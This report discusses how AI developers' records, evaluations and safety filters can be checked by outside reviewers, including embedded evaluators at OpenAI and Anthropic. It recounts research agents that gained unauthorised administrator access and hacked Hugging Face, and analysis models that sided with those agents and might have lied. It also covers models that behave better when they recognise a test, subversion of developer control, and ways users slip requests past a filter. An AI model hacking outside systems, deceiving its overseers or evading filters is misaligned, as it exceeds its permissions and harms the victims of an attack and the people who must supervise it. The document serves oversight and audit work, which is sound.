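The company also has a Croissant file for each dataset and an inventory of the finished product. A reviewer would use the records like this:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the homework answers, and under what licence? | The Croissant file for that dataset |
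| Which datasets and software libraries went into Heron? | The SPDX or CycloneDX inventory |
| Did the lawyers approve the data before training? | Log entries 3 and 4 |
| Did the company release the model that it tested? | The weights' hash in entries 5, 6 and 8 |
| Did the contractor copy the answers from a rival's model? | None of these. The reviewer would have to examine the answers or question the contractor. |

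Entry 3 includes the words "for research only", which is awkward for the company because Heron is a commercial product. Suppose someone deletes those words. The entry's hash is no longer c08, but entry 4 still contains c08, so software that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the person would have to recalculate the hashes of entries 3 to 8.

Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do that in moments. The chain is good evidence only if someone outside the company holds a later hash. If the company had sent d3a to the reviewer on release day, the reviewer would see that the rewritten log ends in a different hash and know that something had changed.

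Deleting entries from the end causes the same problem. Entries 1 to 5 are still a valid chain without the later ones, so the company could remove a bad test result and everything after it. Ojewale and colleagues say that recalculating the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short, but this is true only if the reviewer knows how the log should end. Their design allows for signatures and outside timestamping, which would help.

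No chain can reveal an event that the company never logged. Suppose the developers also trained Heron on 5,000 answers from a rival's model and left the callback out of the script for that round. If they did this after entry 5, the released weights would no longer match 2fb. But if they did it before saving the final weights, 2fb would be the hash of a model that included the extra training, and every link would be intact. To catch them, the reviewer would have to re-run some of the training or compare the log with something the developers didn't write, such as a cloud provider's bill for computing time.

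### How complete published records are

Most of the measurements come from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of about two million models there had a model card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. Popular models have cards more often. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, though the cards varied widely in quality.

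The contents of model cards vary between samples. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80 had nothing on interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that only 5.55% of 5,027 models for software work had reported evaluation results. The two studies looked at different models, and a card can mention a metric without giving a score.

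In the largest test of machine-readable records, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used OWASP's software to generate a CycloneDX record for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026).

| Field | Share of records with it |
|---|---|
| Model name, type and version | 100% |
| Any description | Nearly 100% |
| A description that was more than a placeholder | 0.2% (211 records) |
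| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |

The software also scored each record out of 100. It divided the fields into five categories and, before some small penalties for missing fields, calculated

score = Σ (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × the category's weight

The average score was 54.3, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. That seems generous, because every record got the full 20 points for "required fields", such as a serial number and the version of the format, which the software can fill in without any information about the model. Even the lowest-scoring record would have met a pass mark of 45. It scored 46.6, with fewer than 2 points coming from the model-card fields that cover matters like training data and limitations.

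The figure of 211 descriptions probably understates how many models publishers have described. Most popular models have a card with at least some text, so the software may have failed to convert that text into a description field. The text might be good enough for a reviewer working by hand, but it is little better than no description for a reviewer with thousands of models to check.

These studies cover openly published models, so they can't show how good a leading developer's internal records are. Those records may be much better or much worse.

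### Complete records that mislead

A record can be valid and still be false. The main example in Croissant's specification has two fields for SHA-256 hashes, but their values have 32 characters instead of 64, so no file could match them. The error is presumably accidental, and a reviewer who downloaded the files would soon notice it. A false licence or an invented source is much harder to spot, because the reviewer has to look outside the dataset to check it.

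Fields can also be accurate but ambiguous. A short sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group describes a model that detects the mood of a text. The record gives the model's F1 score, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, as about 0.47, but doesn't name the test. A worse model's record could list 0.90 from an easier test, and software comparing the two fields would pick the worse model.

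*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives a more worrying example from published tests of how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in its prompt. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no examples of the model leaking an address, 51% with one example and 84% with three. A developer could truthfully enter any of these figures in a field called "disclosure rate".

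Even a version number can be ambiguous. For live datasets, which keep growing, Croissant recommends against changing the version number just because new data arrives, and against giving a hash for a file that is still changing. Two developers could follow these rules and both record that they trained on version 2.0 of a news archive, even though they used articles from different years. For a review, each should also keep a frozen copy, or at least a hash, of the data they used.

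In 2026, the NeurIPS conference began requiring the responsible-AI fields in the Croissant file for every dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) say in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers will be alerted to missing metadata. They also offer a validator that checks whether a file is complete and correctly formatted. The rule will probably get many researchers to write down limitations they would otherwise have left out. But a file can be complete even if the researcher entered "no known biases" without looking for any.

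Many people won't keep records unless they are required to. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. A machine-learning engineer at a startup told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritize documentation" and described spending a lot of time explaining things as a result.

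A false entry is more useful to a reviewer than a blank. If Heron's developer had falsely recorded that teachers wrote the homework answers, the reviewer could ask for the teachers' contracts, and the developer would struggle to claim later that it had misunderstood. This works only if someone traces some of the entries back to their original source. The reviewer can choose which entries at random, as with re-running training.

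## Interchangeable reviewers, test tools and model parts

Suppose six developers agree to let ten reviewers test their models. If every developer has its own login system, request format and log layout, each reviewer has to write a separate adapter for each developer, which makes 6 × 10 = 60 adapters. With a shared standard, each developer writes one adapter between its own systems and the standard, and each reviewer writes one for its own tools, which makes 6 + 10 = 16. An eleventh reviewer would have to write six adapters without the standard but only one with it.

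If each piece of software took an engineer three weeks, the standard would save 44 × 3 = 132 weeks, or about two and a half years of one person's work. That isn't much for six AI companies, but the standard would matter more to a small reviewer, such as a university group, which could connect to all six developers in 3 weeks instead of 18.

The sixty pairs would still need permission to work together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, so a developer could build a perfect adapter and still approve no reviewers. Standard contract terms would help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says an agreement should cover access rights, security and information handling, the reviewer's independence, and legal protection. It also warns that nobody can easily predict every kind of access a reviewer will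 need.

Skilled reviewers are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even the lightest kind of audit they describe would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Sixty such audits would cost $18 million to $36 million, and most of that would presumably pay for people's time, not for connecting software. They suggest training academics, including graduate students, to enlarge the pool of reviewers.

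### Running one test on many models

Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute, lets a reviewer change one part of a test without rewriting the rest. A test, which Inspect calls a task, has three main parts:

- The **dataset** holds the questions or assignments, usually with correct answers or marking instructions.
- The **solver** is the procedure for getting an answer. It can be a single prompt, or an agent that uses software tools for hours.
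- The **scorer** turns each answer into a mark.

The reviewer names the model separately from the task when starting the test, and Inspect translates the requests into the form the developer's interface accepts. A reviewer who has tested one company's model on 200 requests for help with fraud can run the same requests on another company's model by changing the name and the access key. Inspect also saves a log of the prompts, answers and marks, so a second reviewer can apply a different scorer to the saved answers without querying the model again.

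For work on a model's internals, researchers can use NNsight, a software library that runs experiments either on their own computer or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the US research service mentioned earlier. A remote experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program that names a model, a prompt and a place inside the network, such as the output of layer 40.
2. The program specifies what to do there. It might copy the activations, or replace them with others and let the model continue.
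3. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. NDIF runs the model, carries out the instructions at the chosen layer, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

The researcher doesn't need to download the model or own the hardware to run it, and several people can share one loaded copy. Switching between a local and a remote run takes little more than changing one setting.

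Moving the experiment to a different model is harder. Software can translate between the layer names used by different model families, but layer 40 may be near the end of one network and in the middle of another. A probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's, because the same position in the activation vector doesn't have the same meaning in both models. The reviewer can reuse the training procedure to make a new probe.

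Common formats for model weights help reviewers who have the files. A file in Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, starts with an index that gives the name, shape, number type and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. One program can therefore open, hash or compare the weights of many different models. Loading the file also can't run hidden code, which was a danger with the older Python format that many developers used.

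A Safetensors file doesn't include the software that combines the tables of weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, or the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. With the wrong template, a reviewer could load the correct weights and still get worse answers than customers do, usually without seeing an error message.

### The same test with different scores

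In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it. Astra is therefore behind Claude when both use the standard setup, but looks ahead if its adapted score is compared with Claude's standard one.

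Astra's higher result is better evidence of what the model can do with well-prepared tools, which matters if the reviewer is worried about a determined criminal. The result from the standard setup is better for comparing models, though it isn't perfectly fair, because a setup can happen to suit one company's models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run both setups and report both numbers.

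The differences can be much less obvious than this. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article on a community project to record evaluations in a common format, describes a long investigation into mismatched scores, which concluded that the scores came from different harnesses.

For a score to mean the same thing to two reviewers, the record would need at least:

| Setting | How it can change the score |
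|---|---|
| Exact model version and standing instructions | An update changes the answers |
| Prompt and template | A model may answer correctly but in a form that the scorer rejects |
| Tools and time limits | An agent that can run code solves more tasks |
| Number of attempts | A model that solves a task 30% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries |
| Scorer | One grading model accepts an answer that another rejects |
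| Excluded tasks | Dropping tasks that crashed may remove the hardest ones |

Readers can't learn what a test was for from even a complete list of its settings. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating an evaluation's purpose and context of use. A test that imitates ordinary users may provide little evidence of what experts with bad intentions could do.

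### When a second auditor repeats the work

Suppose one auditor concludes, "In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." A second auditor who wants to check this needs to know how hard the first one looked. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) provide a standard way to describe that.

| Level | Length | Main access | What an audit could still miss |
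|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning and probabilities, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, safety records, interviews across the company, part of the training data | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
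| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-2 might cost $1 million or more, and the upper two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

A level doesn't specify what the second auditor should do, so Brundage and colleagues also want a standard process. The auditor would agree on the scope, get access, gather and analyse evidence, verify it, monitor for changes and report. They suggest writing down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results. The full report should contain enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps, except for techniques unique to the first auditor. An oversight body could then test an auditor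 by having a second one redo the work.

The two results won't match exactly. Suppose the model passes 70% of all tasks of a certain kind, and each auditor draws a separate random sample of 200. In 95% of such pairs, chance alone would keep the results within about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points of each other. If one auditor gets 66% and the other 73%, neither has necessarily made a mistake. They should agree before the second audit how large a gap would need explaining.

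Auditors also have to agree on how to turn a score into a judgement. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 published lists of AI risks, most of which don't explain how to test for the risks they list. Their own list gives each risk a permanent identifier, so two auditors can at least confirm that they tested for the same one. For the email-address test mentioned earlier, they assign severities of 1, 4 and 5 to the rates of 0%, 51% and 84%. They base the grade on the worst of these, which gives an E. An auditor who averaged the three rates would get 45% and might report a moderate problem.

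Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish the thresholds for this example but keep most others private. A second auditor could therefore test for the same risk by a different method but couldn't work out why the first gave a particular grade. Keeping thresholds private protects the company's business but makes its auditors harder to replace.

In 2025, Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed audit cards, which would give readers the basic facts about any review under six headings: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the resources and access, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the findings. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as the auditors' access and conflicts of interest.

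*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report their own evaluations, starting with tests of chemical and biological dangers. The standard covers what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. A reviewer could use such a report to repeat the developer's tests.

Confidentiality can prevent anyone outside the first team from repeating a review. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second auditor would therefore need to see the same material, and might still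 reach a different conclusion. METR has published its methods in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so another reviewer could follow the same steps if a company granted access.

### AEF-1, a standard for the reviewers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has written AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which reviewers work. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator that founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 in *Governance* as a standard and checklist and dates it to December 4, 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency.

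Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the findings. Evaluators choose their own methods, disclose potential conflicts of interest, and publish a policy for handling them. A developer that switched evaluators under these terms would have less opportunity to bargain for a friendlier review.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of such disclosure. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees. It received none directly from AI developers. Readers can take this into account when Transluce reviews either company, but Transluce still depends on these donations.

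Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. A reviewer who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

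One of the evaluators in METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but somebody comparing checklists would not have learned of the talks.

The clause on control also doesn't expressly stop AI companies from controlling firms that evaluate their competitors. If OpenAI held a stake in a firm that evaluates Anthropic, the firm would have to disclose it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an assessor in November 2026. The announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

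Bak-Coleman calls some of these evaluations "clearly captured", but the examples show conflicts of interest and don't show that anyone changed a finding. Still, the gaps in the checklist would be easy to close. It could cover the past four years and any current job talks, and its question about control could apply to competitors as well as the developer.

### Replacing a safety filter

Suppose a company wants to replace the filter in its chatbot that blocks requests for help with weapons. The new filter is cheaper and does better in its supplier's tests. It connects to the same software as the old one and also returns a number between 0 and 1, but its interface has to specify much more than that.

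| What to specify | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which text the filter reads | It sees only the latest message, so a user splits a dangerous request across several |
| Maximum length | It ignores everything after 2,000 tokens, so a user puts the request at the end of a long document |
| Meaning of the score | The old filter gave a probability, and the new one gives a severity |
| Categories | "Weapons" covers toxic chemicals in one filter but not the other |
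| Timing | It checks the finished reply after the user has read most of it |
| Behaviour on failure | When the filter crashes, the system lets every request through |
| Updates | The supplier changes the filter without telling anyone |

The company needs to reset its blocking threshold for the new filter. If the old filter blocked anything that scored above 0.7 and this stopped 1% of harmless requests, the company could run the same requests through the new filter and find the score that also stops 1%, perhaps 0.55. It could then compare how many dangerous requests each filter catches.

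The reviewer can still use the labelled collection of harmless and dangerous requests, the checks on format and speed, and the results for the model with no filter, if nothing else has changed. The reviewer has to repeat any test of the complete system.

Testing a new filter with old attacks can give misleading results. If testers spent months finding ways around the old filter, most of their successful prompts exploit weaknesses specific to that filter. The new filter may stop nearly all of those prompts, but testers might still find a new way past it within a day. To compare the filters fairly, they would have to spend a similar amount of effort attacking the new one.

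A filter that performs better on its own can still make the whole system worse. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests. Without a filter, the model refuses 900 and answers the other 100.

- The old filter misses 50 of the 1,000, and its misses have nothing to do with the model's. About 10% of those 50 are requests that the model would answer, so 5 dangerous answers get out.
- The new filter misses only 30. But both it and the model struggle with rare languages, and all 30 are requests that the model would answer. So 30 dangerous answers get out.

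The new filter scores better, 97% instead of 95%, but the system lets through six times as many dangerous answers. A reviewer who had approved the model and the filter separately would have missed this, even if both measurements were correct. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means judging a whole system or company from one part of it.

### Changing the model itself

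Developers can also add a part to the network. In machine learning, an "adapter" usually means a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without replacing the original ones. A common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights **W** as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

**W**′ = **W** + **B** · **A**

For a layer 8,192 values wide, **W** has about 67 million numbers. If **B** has 16 columns and **A** has 16 rows, together they have 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Because adapters are this small, a company could keep one large model and switch quickly between a legal adapter and a medical one.

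An adapter will load without an error into any model whose weight tables have the right names and shapes. That often includes the next version of the model it was trained on, whose weights may be quite different. To prevent this mismatch, the interface should require the hash of the exact base model. It should also require a list of the layers the adapter changes and how strongly to apply it.

Two adapters that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a value inside the network has to reach 1 to set off a behaviour. Each adapter alone raises the value from 0 to 0.6, which isn't enough, but both together raise it to 1.2. Real networks have many such thresholds, so testing each adapter separately can't show how the combination will behave.

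Even one round of harmless training can make an earlier safety test result out of date. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning. Newer models may be less affected, but a developer who fine-tunes an approved model can't assume that its earlier refusal score still applies.

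Compression can change a result too. In the secure-enclave experiment described earlier, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored about six percentage points lower on a knowledge test than the 16-bit version. A compressed copy might therefore pass a test of dangerous knowledge that the full model would fail. The reverse is also possible, because compression could weaken a model's refusals more than its knowledge.

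A reviewer can't repeat every test after every change, so it makes sense to decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires. For example, a new filter or adapter could require the full set of attacks, and a compressed copy only the most important safety tests. Component inventories would show what had changed, but Brundage and colleagues say the field has no agreed threshold for when a change requires a new review.

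### The costs of a common standard

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) reported that, as of November 2024, no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI. There are now several, and some of them could make weak tests harder to replace. Once ten reviewers have years of scores from one test, they have a reason to keep using it even after they find a better one, because they couldn't compare scores from the new test with those of earlier models.

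Some tests are also easier to standardise than others. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies, published best practices for outside evaluators in July 2026. They cover automated evaluations but not tests of agents or red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find failures. That is a reasonable starting point, but agents and creative attackers cause some of the most serious problems. A company that only has to meet the written standard could do very well on the tests that are easiest to automate.

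Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so it may be premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" claims about that risk. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. This is a strong argument against a fixed pass mark for loss of control, but a much weaker one against common file formats and connections, which would help researchers try new methods on more models.

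Developers have more reason to train for a test if every reviewer uses it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on a reviewer's test questions without consent, and suggest planting "canary" data in the questions to help detect whether a model was trained on them. Neither measure stops a developer from writing similar questions. A widely used test harness could also give tests a recognisable style, which might help a model distinguish them from ordinary use.

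Using the same tools also makes reviewers more likely to miss the same things. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 70% chance of finding a flaw. If they work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second repeats the first one's test exactly and gets the same result, the chance is 30%, the same as with one reviewer. Repeating the test may reveal that the first reviewer was dishonest or careless, but it can't reveal a flaw that the test doesn't cover.

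The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments 2* (2025), which describes practices at the forum's member companies, distinguishes between confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and adding expertise. Standard tools suit confirming claims well, but a reviewer who is adding an independent method should probably start from different tools and questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish how their conclusions differ.

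Tests can also become obsolete quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to ARC Prize. By November, one had scored 100% with an adapted setup. A standard that adopted the test in spring as a sign of unusual ability would have needed rewriting by year's end, but Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to update.

It would be safer to standardise the things that change slowly, such as how to request access, what a log must contain, and how to report conflicts of interest and test settings. The tests themselves could carry version numbers and expiry dates. Government institutes have not settled how strictly to standardise even the reports. UK AISI describes a discussion in which participants thought templates for outside evaluators could be useful, but left open how flexible they should be.

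Reviewers could also split their time, for example by spending 12 of 20 working days on common tests that let readers compare companies and the other 8 on whatever looks suspicious. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope partway through, because important problems may appear only once the work has begun. Results from those 8 days would be hard to compare with other reviewers' results, but the reviewers might find problems that the standard doesn't cover.

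## Reviewers working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access close to an employee's. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the first such review of a leading AI company took place in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. By December, Anthropic was working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. The terms vary so much that readers can't tell from the word "embedded" what a reviewer could see or publish.

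### Why some evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before its release to the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

- Some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a model might start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.
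- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs and how staff respond to an alarm.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The Hugging Face break-in in July supports the first point. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so nobody would have sent it to outsiders for a pre-release test. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

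An embedded reviewer might have had a chance to warn OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems on June 26, and their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some of its tests, investigated, and approved a restart on July 7. The attack began four days later. A reviewer who had read the June transcripts could have argued against the restart. But OpenAI's own staff had better access than any reviewer would, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. A reviewer with access could also have missed the problem by looking in the wrong place.

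Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. The claims below are Apollo's, and the right-hand column shows roughly what a reviewer would need to check each one.

| Claim | What the reviewer would need |
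|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules and transcripts |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | The model, and plenty of computing power |
| The model never attempted it during internal use | The company's own usage logs |
| Somebody would notice if the model reasoned about it | Unedited reasoning, and the monitoring system |

An outsider with good remote access to the model could test the second claim, but the first and third depend on records that developers rarely share outside the company. *Embedded Assessments* argues that working on site makes it safer to show such records, because the company can supervise the reviewer and limit what leaves. It also notes that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

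In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on September 12, and companies also signed a White House accord, which the next section covers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these promises but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if reviewers lacked access or resources, or if their findings did not much affect the company's decisions.

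### What METR could get without embedding

Before these promises, METR had persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. Each company could decide which of its non-public facts appeared in the public report, but none had the right to approve the report itself.

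The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing its private report. METR says it offered this option partly to preserve its working relationships. For the same reason, it objected to redactions only when they seemed important, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

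That account is remarkably frank. Each decision is defensible, since four companies might not have joined on stricter terms, but all the decisions favour the companies. Readers would have learned little about which company had the weakest safeguards.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research were supposed to spend two days on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time, and the extra visits made a large difference.

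For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript records all of one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR noted that the set might be incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, based on whether the agent had used the message board where the attackers coordinated. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

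The team used the new material to correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" throughout the agents' messages and thought it was a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. A report written after the original two days would probably have included this mistake.

METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had separately provided a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of their transcripts had small gaps. This check would have caught an honest mistake or a clumsy omission, but not a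 careful deception, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. It needed the models because most transcripts were far too long for a person to read. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers spot-checked. METR warns that these copies made errors, often took the side of the agent they were reading about, and might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation itself, because it had taken part in the attack.

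A second opinion from another company's model would have been useful, but OpenAI was unlikely to send its raw transcripts to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines could avoid that problem. A contract could let reviewers bring their own analysis model.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions. OpenAI had asked them to add one of these, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. They agreed to leave out whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's report. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and was not asked to confirm it, so METR's report is not an endorsement of that account.

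### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic began giving METR much broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like" and says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can use almost the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

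Work already under way still followed older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published five days after the announcement, and the METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

In its next report, the October assessment mentioned earlier, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much deeper access than for its previous report, and the new report was much more heavily redacted. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely.

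The new terms aren't necessarily worse, since a reviewer who has spent weeks in the company's systems could reveal many more secrets than one who has read a single document written for reviewers. But the public may have to trust the reviewer's judgement in a deep review, whereas they can often check the reasoning in a shallow one themselves.

Accenture could bring many more people to this work than METR, which has a team of six at Anthropic. But a large consulting firm with many corporate clients is also more likely than a small non-profit to have other business with the companies it reviews. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm could meet those conditions and still hope to win more work from the company.

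### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. According to the company's announcement, the four organizations will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

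Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining its four claims about subversion. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to detect behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

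Mowshowitz says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but the public can't rely on it the way it could rely on a report written for outsiders.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete public account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the company's written safety arguments. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

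The table compares the main embedded arrangements.

| | METR at OpenAI, July and August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Almost everything Anthropic's risk team can use | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts |
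| Support from the company | No pay, about $400,000 of model use | Hardware and office space | Tools and computing power | No pay, but computing, devices and workspace |
| Limits on publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

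### A draft specification for access

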